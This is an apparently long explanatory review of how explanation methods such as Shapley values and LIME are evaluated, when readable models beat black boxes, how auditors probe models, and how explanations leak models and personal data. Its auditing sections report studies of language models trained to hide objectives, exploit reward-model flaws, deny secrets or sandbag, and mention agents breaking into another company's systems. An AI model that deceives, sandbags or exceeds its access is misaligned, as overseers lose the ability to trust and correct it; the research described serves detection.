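|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Shapley values, by random sampling | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| LIME | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The two Shapley methods estimate the same quantity, so the gap between 0.67 and 0.14 probably comes mostly from estimation error. However, Lee and colleagues tested random sampling on only 100 prompts and the other methods on 1,000. The task also suits the method that removes one word at a time, because there is only one trigger word.

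Planting rules in a model gives the clearest answers of these tests, but only about that model. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that performance on hand-built networks may not carry over to real ones.

### Predicting the model from its explanations

Researchers can test whether explanations help people predict a model by showing them some explanations and asking what the model will return for new inputs. The answers also depend on what people already know. Even without an explanation, most people would guess that a low income lowers a loan score, so the test needs some cases in which the model behaves unexpectedly and a comparison group that sees no explanations. People may also do badly because a chart is confusing, even if the explanation is faithful.

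Studies of how people use explanations give reasons for caution. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites one in which data scientists misunderstood popular explanation tools and could not use them effectively to find faults in models. In another study, supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing the models' mistakes.

Replacing the person with a fixed rule removes these human factors. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested whether attributions could predict if raising an input slightly would raise the output. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and chose 20 cases from each. They found the true answer for each tested input by querying the network with 20 nearby values. Their rule predicted a rise if the attribution exceeded a threshold,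 and they tried 40 thresholds.

The predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages slopes along a path from the baseline to the input. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) later tested SHAP on a language model's internal features. The sizes of the SHAP values had a correlation of only about 0.26 with the effects of changing those features, and the experiment detected no relation between the signs of the values and the direction of the effects.

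### What Shapley values cannot show

Ana's Shapley value for income is 0.4, but switching her income off lowers her score by 0.5, because the Shapley value credits debt with half of the joint effect of income and debt. The gap is small, and the sign is right. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for richer models the attribution may give no information about what happens when an input changes.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline prediction, which is the efficiency property of Shapley values. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

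The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around its present value and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the user cares about. The second is that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with different straight-line behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The loan model's on-or-off inputs can't vary continuously, so Ana's case illustrates the gap but is not an instance of the theorem.

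An example with one input shows why the theorem holds. An applicant asks to borrow £30,000, and the baseline is a population in which half ask for £10,000 and half for £50,000. Each model's score changes linearly between the amounts in the table.

| Amount requested | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| £30,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| £50,000 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Both models give the applicant a score of 0.6 and the baseline an average of 0.4, so the Shapley value is 0.2 in both. But asking for £5,000 more would raise the score to 0.625 in model A and lower it to 0.475 in model B. An applicant who knew only the Shapley value could not tell whether to ask for more or less to raise their score.

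The general result concerns a user who wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as rising and falling, using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly recognizing one behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognizing the other, each calculated for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No way of reading the attributions can guarantee better results than tossing a coin. A positive attribution doesn't imply that raising the input would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't imply that the input has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the inputs had no effect.

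The guarantee concerns the worst case, so Shapley values could still be informative about the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore examined average performance for a very simple family of curves with one input. The attribution had the wrong sign for at least a quarter of them. Their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice, although the tabular models were small. Attributions do give the right answer if the model is known to be a weighted sum.

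### What direct queries can establish

A user who wants to know whether asking for more money would help can query the model with a larger amount. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that repeated queries can reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to an input, if the user knows a limit on how fast the output can change. The method samples values near the original at random and reports an effect only if an output changes by more than a chosen amount, so it never reports an effect that isn't there.

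Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and the user wants to detect a change of 0.01 in the output when the input changes by up to 0.05. By the paper's formula, five queries would detect it with a probability of about 92 per cent. For ten inputs that can change together, a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The limit on the rate of change is also hard to know without seeing inside the model, and a model built from decision trees has no such limit because its output jumps.

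Querying is therefore a good way to answer a narrow question about a few inputs. It can't replace a summary of a model with thousands of inputs, but it can test the summary's most important claims.

### When explanation methods disagree

Many people who use these methods compare several explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies, 22 of whom said they almost always used more than one method. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree. The interviewees cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and the signs of their contributions, but 24 thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable.

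Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top k inputs of two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both explanations include.
- Rank agreement also requires an input to have the same position in both.
- Sign agreement requires an input to be in both and to have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

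The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, cover any set of inputs the user chooses. Rank correlation compares the whole order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If one explanation's top three inputs are income, debt and history, and another's are income, history and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 because they share two inputs, and rank agreement is 1/3 because only income has the same rank in both.

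They applied the measures to six methods on four datasets. LIME's explanations can vary between runs, so they used enough samples for the results to settle. On news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement was higher on COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, but that dataset has only seven inputs, so two random choices of five would have an average feature agreement of 0.71.

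Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. In 68 per cent of responses, people said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When choosing between them, people often cited a method's theory or publication date (33 per cent), or said one explanation fitted their intuition better (32 per cent). Fitting intuition makes an explanation plausible but does not show that it is faithful, and a model's owner can make such explanations look harmless even when the model is not.

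Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb to resolve the disagreements, and five had no clear way to do so. Krishna and colleagues report these two groups together as 86 per cent.

One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to make them agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something developers can control when they train the model. This could spare users some confusion, but agreement doesn't show that an explanation is right, since two methods can make the same mistake.

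Disagreement doesn't show that an explanation is wrong either. Ben's income had a Shapley value of 0 with one baseline and −0.5 with another, and both were exact answers to different questions. The gap between KernelSHAP and random sampling in the trigger-word test looks more like error, because both methods estimate the same quantity. A user can give two methods the same baseline, way of removing inputs and output to explain, then increase the number of samples. If the explanations converge, the disagreement was due to estimation error. If they don't, the methods are probably measuring different things.

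Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about tests of faithfulness. They reconstructed eight such tests in a common form and found that the tests differ in which inputs they compare, what they take the explanation to claim about those inputs, and how they combine the results. All eight measure how accurately an explanation describes the model's behaviour, but they check different claims, so looking for the one correct test would not settle how to judge faithfulness.

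### Judging an explanation against a stated question

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that many failed tests measure something the explanation was never meant to show. Ana's 0.4 is the correct Shapley share of her lead over the baseline, and it is wrong only as a prediction of how far her score would fall without a good income. Bilodeau and colleagues, who criticize these methods, reach much the same practical conclusion. They recommend defining the task first and then choosing a method that solves it.

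Shanklin and colleagues show how this would work for the notices that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. The notices must give the "principal reasons" for the refusal, a requirement that a 2026 change to the regulations left in place. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by calculating Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and reporting the largest.

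The notice should explain why the applicant fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour using somebody who only just qualified as the baseline. The bank's procedure allows this, but the researchers' own illustration used an applicant with much better figures than most.

Knowing what an explanation is for does not settle how it should treat joint effects. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either listed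 reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking the reasons by their individual effects would fix this case but fail when either of two problems alone is enough to cause the penalty. Correcting one would then change nothing, so the notice would mention neither. American rules don't prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons, so a lender would have to justify its choice of method by what the notice is meant to help the applicant do.

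## When is it better to look inside, or to use a readable model?

The bank could avoid choosing an explanation method by using a readable model, such as its original formula, for its lending decisions. It could also keep a complex model but study its weights and its activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). Supporters of both options think querying a black box is often a poor way to understand it, though for different reasons.

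### Replacing the model instead of explaining it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post hoc explanation that always matched a black box would make the black box unnecessary. For example, the rule "lend if income is favourable" matches all eight of the bank's decisions, so the bank could replace its formula with the rule. If an explanation matches the model only 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person cannot tell that it is wrong in their case.

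This argument is strongest against explanations that imitate a whole model. The counterfactual statement that Ben would have got the loan with a good income is completely accurate, even though it could not replace the model. Rudin objects that such counterfactuals don't help people who know something relevant that the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS, the proprietary score for reoffending, does not include the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves. A judge who could read the model would at least notice the omission.

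An imitation can also rely on the wrong inputs, as the rule "lend to northerners" did. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS is probably not linear and may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, which could produce the same pattern.

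COMPAS is also her main example of a black box with a readable rival. On data from Broward County, Florida, three rules predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anybody with more than three prior offences

and no arrest for everyone else. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in under a minute by minimizing

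share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. LIME also balances error against length, but it measures error against another model's outputs, whereas CORELS measures it against the recorded outcomes of the people in the data.

A model with fewer inputs also gives staff fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If staff mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. According to Rudin, such mistakes have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

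### How accurate are readable models?

For tables of meaningful inputs, such as credit records, Rudin finds little difference between neural networks and much simpler models once the data are well prepared. She calls it a myth that a bank would have to give up accuracy to get a readable model for such data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more from being able to read the models, which helped them find and correct mistakes in the data.

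In a 2018 competition to predict credit risk and explain the predictions, Rudin's group entered a two-layer additive model, which combines the inputs into subtotals and then combines the subtotals into a score. Its accuracy was competitive, according to *how transparency changed over time*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum. One competition can't show how often a readable model is competitive, and both readable and complex models have had years to improve since, so a bank would have to compare them again on its own data.

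Rudin suggests two legal requirements that would push companies to consider readable models. The stricter one would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The milder one would make a company that introduces a black box report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The milder requirement looks easier to enforce, since a regulator would not have to find the readable model itself. Rudin warns that companies that charge for each prediction could lose their profits if a readable model were used instead, and she sees no clear way to make money from rules as simple as the three that predict reoffending.

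Rudin's case for readable models is weaker for text, images and audio. Nobody can follow a calculation on a million pixels, and a rule short enough to read would usually be too simple to be accurate. Rudin concedes that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there. She still thinks designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy, for example with models that compare a new case to past ones.

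She also criticizes saliency maps, the usual alternative for images, which highlight the regions that affect a label. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog. The maps show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognizing handwriting and placing advertisements, where a wrong answer does little harm. The hard cases combine high stakes with messy inputs, as when the bank's language model reads Ben's covering letter. As a compromise, the language model could extract a few facts, such as his weekly hours, and a readable formula could do the scoring. The extraction would still be a black box, but Ben could check the extracted facts.

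### Rules that no test has triggered

Suppose the bank's language model rejects any applicant who mentions a particular employer. Ben has never worked there, so no altered copy of his application mentions it, and every explanation of his rejection could be correct without revealing the rule. An auditor might send thousands of other applications and still miss it. Researchers who study the inside of networks make this their main objection to relying on queries alone. As Casper and colleagues argue, queries can reveal a failure but can't normally rule one out.

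Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor wants to know whether a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. With queries alone, the auditor can only collect more cases in which it did not. It would be much better evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations which kind of user had written the message, because the model couldn't act on a distinction missing from its activations. But the auditor can try only some classifiers, and one that fails may just be a bad classifier. They also acknowledge that the most thorough studies of network internals cover simple tasks, and that nobody yet knows how to do the same for large models.

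They also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. If the employer rule came from a batch of biased training examples, reading those examples might be the quickest way to find it.

### Why some researchers stay outside

Rumbelow, an interpretability researcher, defends black-box methods in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I'm Working On Model Agnostic Interpretability*. She worries that the first really dangerous AI system may not resemble today's networks, in which case tools built for them might not work on it. A method that changes inputs and records outputs would work even if the model were a set of water-filled pipes. She is quite uncertain how likely this change is, but thinks a real possibility is enough to justify some research.

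Readers raised several objections. One was that a method that looks inside a model can still carry over to new architectures, so a change of architecture might not be a problem for people who use such methods. Another was that the more kinds of model a theory covers, the less we can learn from it about any of them.

The most concrete objection concerned an imaginary dolphin detector that relies on the blue background when the animal is in water and on the animal's shape otherwise. Explanations of photographs taken at sea would all point to the background, and a user could easily conclude that the detector never uses shape. Someone who found the part of the network that responds to water could work out when it is active, and therefore when the detector stops relying on the background. The objection is right in principle, but finding that part and proving when it is active would be a research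 project in itself. A user who can only query the detector could also test it on a photograph of a dolphin on a beach, but would have to think of that test first.

The best-known cases of unreliable saliency maps involve certain gradient-based methods, which need access to the model's internals, rather than methods that hide part of the input and query the model again.

Black-box methods also need much less help from the developer, and that help can be limited. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation by three outside researchers after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

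### Four teams and a hidden objective

Experiments can test whether more access helps. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model so that they know the right answer, then see who can find the behaviour and with which tools.

Marks and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden objective in a language model. They trained it to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during training, and not to admit doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it and that the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

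The exercise is weaker evidence for internal access than it appears, because the successful teams had more than the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes their success largely to samples of the training data. Training data is neither a model's output nor part of its internal workings, so the exercise supports outside-the-box access at least as much as the study of activations. There was also only one API team, which might have done better on another attempt.

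### When black-box tools did better

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they had it. One kind of model gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret using one tool at a time.

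When the auditor asked for the secret directly, two black-box techniques revealed the coded instruction and the user's gender over 90 per cent of the time. One technique supplies the first words of the model's reply, and the other has the model write the user's next message. Tools that read activations helped too, but less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so its activations contain little about it. Nearly every tool did badly at revealing the secret word.

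In an earlier draft, internal tools were very successful at finding the secret word. The training data for that version were almost all related to the secret, which left unusually obvious traces in the activations. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations. Planted behaviours may therefore be easier to find inside a model than behaviours that arise during ordinary training.

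AuditBench is a larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to conceal it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

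| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or alters internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the reply, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | No | 34.5–35.0% |
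| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The helper model made a bigger difference than the underlying technique. Without the helper, the agent often neglected a useful tool, and it never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest models, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models whose planted behaviours were better concealed. The drop was partly due to the agent using the tools, Claude Haiku 4.5. When the planted behaviour was cheating on programming tests, an internal tool correctly found features related to programming competitions, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might have followed the clue, so these figures measure the agent's skill as well as the value of internal access.

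The black-box lead also depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. Half had learned it from invented documents describing it, and such a model tends to produce similar documents when made to continue raw text. The tool that prompts models this way succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on that half. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

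It is also debatable whether these tools count as black-box. They don't read weights or activations, but many ordinary APIs don't let a customer write the start of the model's reply or have the model generate text as the user.

### When training access helped

An auditor who can finetune the model has another way to bring out hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that one finetuning method worked on all seven AuditBench models in its experiment. The researchers chose these seven from 13 because they showed their behaviour clearly enough, so the result isn't comparable with the success rates in the table.

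*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gave investigators the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and the other team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations, the investigators had classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three models that did not sandbag. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, while guessing by coin toss would typically get two or three right.

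Classifiers trained on activations gave better evidence than the black-box tests but also raised false alarms. Training on a single correct answer restored both sandbagging models to full performance, which would be very useful for finding out what a model can do. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. The exercise had only one team of investigators and too few models to estimate how often each approach would work.

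### Matching the access to the question

Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as auditors for three tasks, varying both access and the number of queries. The relative value of access and queries depended on what the auditor had to determine.

The number of queries mattered most for estimating the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditor network, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is calculated from the model's outputs.

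Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect a developer who secretly reported the model's response to a different input. For example, the bank might send the auditor another applicant's decision and call it Ben's. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Seeing the score helped, and so did seeing activations, including those closest to the input, which probably retain details of the application that later layers lose.

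The remaining task was to detect lies told by four language models. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the probability of ranking a random lie above a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. Auditors with 100 labelled replies and one layer of activations scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 replies and no activations. Adding more layers barely improved the score. But even with full access, the auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie missing from their training, and for one kind, more access made the results worse.

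These auditors learned from examples with known answers, which real auditors seldom have, and two of the tasks used very small models. Still, the pattern is consistent enough with the larger exercises to suggest what to ask for.

| Question | Most useful access |
|---|---|
| Would Ben have got the loan with a better income? | A few queries |
| Does the model approve northerners and southerners equally often? | Many queries, or a large file of past decisions |
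| Is this really the model's output for Ben? | Scores and activations |
| What could the model do if it were not underperforming? | Permission to train it |
| Does the model follow a rule that nobody has thought to test? | Training data first, then a wide search with queries, with internal tools to suggest where to look |
| Can Ben follow the whole decision himself? | A readable model |

Even full access to the model would not guarantee that an auditor could tell whether it follows the untested rule. If the bank decides loans from a few dozen figures, it should therefore try a readable model before commissioning any audit, because an employee could look for such a rule by reading the model. If it decides them from covering letters, it probably can't use a readable model, and would need to negotiate the auditor's access.

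## What does an explanation give away about the model?

An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement before looking inside the bank's model, but the bank sends explanations to any applicant who asks, and some applicants may work for a competitor. Any information that helps Ben predict how the bank would treat a different application also helps the competitor predict it. Someone who can predict the decision on every application has a working copy of the model. Model extraction means building such a copy from what a service returns.

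In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) give three reasons why a company might want to keep a model secret. The model may be commercially valuable, people who know how it works may game it, and it may leak private information about the people in its training data.

### One gradient or 23 scores

Suppose a bank adds up 22 weighted inputs and a fixed starting amount, called the intercept:

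score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₂x₂₂

A competitor has to find 23 numbers, the 22 weights and b. Each score gives one equation, so the competitor needs 23 queries, chosen so that no equation follows from the others. The gradient of this formula is the list of weights, so one gradient reveals all 22, and the score for the same application then gives b.

Shapley values can reveal the weights almost as quickly. If the bank compares each applicant with a single baseline applicant, an input's Shapley value in this formula is its weight times the difference between the two applicants on that input. A competitor who knows the difference can divide the Shapley value by it to get the weight. In the credit bureau's formula, for example, Ana's Shapley values of 0.6 and 0.4 were the same as the weights. An input on which she matched the baseline would have a Shapley value of 0, so the competitor would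 need another applicant to find its weight.

Neural networks are harder to copy, but gradients still help. Milli and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, whose units stay off until their input is positive. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network behaves like a linear formula, so its gradient stays the same. If the gradient differs between two very close inputs, one unit has probably switched, and the difference gives that unit's weights, except that all their signs may be flipped. The method finds these switches by repeatedly halving a line between two inputs.

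The number of queries grows roughly as h log h for a network with h hidden units, regardless of the number of inputs. If the queries return only outputs, the number grows at least as fast as h times the number of inputs. The proof requires the hidden units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so it doesn't cover networks with more hidden units than inputs.

Milli and colleagues trained copies of image classifiers to match both the outputs and the gradients of the originals. On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary ones. On small colour photographs, copying the same kind of network took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. The reduction almost disappeared when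 the researchers used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, so someone who guesses the wrong design may gain little from gradients.

Counting queries also exaggerates the saving, because a gradient is a much longer reply than a prediction. The gradient for a digit image contains 784 numbers, one per pixel, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840.

### Copying from counterfactuals

A counterfactual shows where the decision changes. Suppose a bank lends if

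3 × income + 4 × savings ≥ 30

with both amounts in units of £10,000. An applicant with an income of £20,000 and savings of £10,000 scores 10. In straight-line distance, the closest applicant who would get a loan has an income of £44,000 and savings of £42,000. The increases, £24,000 and £32,000, are in the ratio 3 to 4, the same as the weights, because the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. The new applicant is also exactly on the boundary, so the competitor now knows the whole decision rule.

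If the bank instead measures distance by adding up the changes, the closest successful applicant has the same income but savings of £60,000. The competitor learns one point on the boundary and that savings carry more weight, but not how much more. This explanation reveals less about the model, and the applicant may find it easier to follow because only savings change.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove the general result for linear classifiers in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. If the bank measures straight-line distance, one exact counterfactual is enough to extract the model. If it measures distance by adding up the changes to each input, their method can need one more counterfactual than there are inputs, so a model with 22 inputs can take 23. Robust counterfactuals, which still work if the applicant's figures turn out slightly different, double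 the number of queries. The results assume that the inputs can take any value and that the service returns exact counterfactuals, so a bank that rounds its figures would give away less.

A decision tree divides applicants into boxes, such as incomes above £30,000 with savings below £10,000, and makes the same decision for everyone in a box. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, copy the boxes exactly:

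1. They take a region of possible inputs and request the closest counterfactual to its centre.
2. The inputs that changed show where the tree splits, so they cut the region there.
3. They repeat this in each part until the service finds no counterfactual, which means that everyone in that part gets the same decision.

Working out the original loan decisions would take three queries. The first would show that income matters, and the other two would show that nothing else changes the decision for applicants with good or poor incomes.

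The method also works for random forests. On COMPAS data, it copied forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly, using 74 to 148 queries on average. Some of these forests had over 9,000 nodes, but the data had only five inputs, three of them yes-or-no, so many branches were probably redundant. A tree that splits each of ten inputs in three places could take about two million queries in the worst case.

The service must also return the closest counterfactual within any region the caller specifies. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that real services rarely do this.

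In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) needed only an ordinary counterfactual for each query to copy a model. They trained a neural network on the queries, the counterfactuals and the original model's decisions for both. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the original when the copier had similar data but did not know the original network's design.

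| Data | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | Predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89.0% | 94.9% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 89.1% | 93.4% | 85.0% (1,192 queries) |
| Credit-card default | 96.9% | 98.0% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

Copies improved further when the service returned several different counterfactuals per query, which applicants might also prefer. Having similar data made a large difference. When the copier invented census records at random instead, the copy agreed with the original model only about 85 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries.

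The predictions-only copies look too weak for a fair comparison. They were right for 76.1 per cent of people in the census data and 77.9 per cent of the credit-card customers. Giving everybody the more common answer would have scored about the same, because about 76 per cent of people in the census data earn $50,000 or less and about 78 per cent of the credit-card customers don't default. If the copies did this, a copier could have matched them without learning anything about individual applicants, and better training might have closed much of the gap without any counterfactuals.

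### How much does the explanation add?

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies, argue that researchers should measure what an explanation adds to the same attack:

added leakage = success with predictions and explanations − success with predictions only

One measure of a copier's success is how often the copy agrees with the original model. For a fair comparison, the copier must have the same background knowledge and number of queries with and without explanations. Many studies also change the attack method when they add explanations, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the explanations.

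The review also finds that researchers use the term "black-box" for services that reveal very different amounts about a model. Some return only a decision, some add a counterfactual, and some return a full gradient. None of these services publishes the weights directly, but a yes-or-no decision from the 22-input formula gives a competitor one bit of information, while a gradient gives all 22 weights. A bank that calls its model a black box has therefore said little about how easy the model is to copy.

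Explanations sometimes give very little help in copying a model. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues that the review describes, explanations raised the accuracy of copied image classifiers by at most 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two simple datasets, but by up to 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones. Copying can still take many queries even when explanations greatly reduce the number. Miura and colleagues reached 81 per cent accuracy on small colour photographs with 2.5 million queries when they had gradients, compared with 20 million without them.

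Magara and colleagues made the most careful comparison for tabular data. They started with Autolycus, an existing method that uses LIME or SHAP explanations to choose its next queries. Autolycus changes the features that the explanation ranks highest. With LIME, it also tries values just outside the ranges into which LIME divides each numeric feature. The researchers tested the rankings and the range boundaries separately on six datasets and five types of model.

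The rankings gave no overall advantage. Agreement with the original model was on average 0.2 percentage points lower with SHAP's rankings than with inputs chosen at random, and 0.6 points lower with LIME's. The results varied widely between models, and both averages were too close to zero to show a real effect.

The ranges helped more, raising agreement by 6.7 points on average and by 41 points in one case. But LIME's default ranges do not depend on the model. They come from the quartiles of its background data, which divide the values into four equal groups, so a copier with similar data can calculate them without querying the service. In the 12 cases where the ranges clearly helped, the copier's own ranges worked about as well as the service's. One example of each class was sometimes enough to calculate useful ranges. The service's ranges were clearly better, by 5.4 points, only when the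 copier had no examples of most classes.

Magara and colleagues then built a method that uses no explanations. It calculates its own ranges, spreads its queries more widely, and searches between inputs that received different decisions. Its copies agreed with the original models 80.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 76.3 per cent for Autolycus. It did worse on the two datasets with only categorical features, where ranges have little meaning.

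This is good evidence that a bank using LIME or SHAP on ordinary tabular data would gain little secrecy by refusing to explain its decisions. But the copier had the advantage of receiving probabilities and knowing what type of model to train. The result doesn't extend to gradients or counterfactuals, which contain information about the model that nobody could calculate from similar data alone.

### What explanations reveal about people

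An explanation can also help someone find out whether a person's record was in the training data. For a hospital's model, this could reveal that the person was a patient. Models often behave slightly differently on records they were trained on than on new ones, and this can affect the explanation, for example by changing the distance to the closest counterfactual.

The risk varies a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues describe a test by Pawelczyk and colleagues on credit data, in which an attack based on this distance identified 5.1 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other records. At that error rate, random guessing would have identified 1 per cent of training records. On several other combinations of data and explanation method, the attack did little better than chance.

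Explanations can reveal the details of the person they are about, even if that person was never in the training data. In a linear formula, anyone who knows the weights and the baseline can calculate Ana's inputs from her Shapley values:

her value = baseline value + Shapley value / weight

Somebody who intercepted a letter listing her Shapley values could work out her finances. Real services usually return approximate values and use more complex models, so the reconstruction would be less exact. Duddu and Boutet found that explanations could also help predict a person's race or sex when the model did not receive it as an input, because other inputs were related to it.

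### What the defences protect, and what they cost

**Query limits** slow copying. They work best against methods that need millions of queries and worst when the explanations are most informative. In the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, 250 queries were enough for a copy to reach about 90 per cent agreement or more with the original model. The copier can send all of them at once because none depends on an earlier answer, so they may look like ordinary use. The copier can also split them among several accounts. Honest researchers often need more than 250 queries. DBSA, the synonym test described earlier, can take tens of thousands for one application, so a strict limit could prevent the audit and still allow copying.

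Adding noise protects the model only if it hides what the copier needs. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs for a cleaner picture, made almost no difference to copying in tests by Milli and colleagues. In another study covered by Oksuz and colleagues, small alterations to explanations changed the accuracy of the copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Noise can be better at protecting training data. In the DeepLeak study, clipping, masking and noise reduced leakage about which records were in the training data by 46.5 to 95 per cent, with an average loss of usefulness of at most 3.3 per cent. The study did not test whether the same changes prevent copying.

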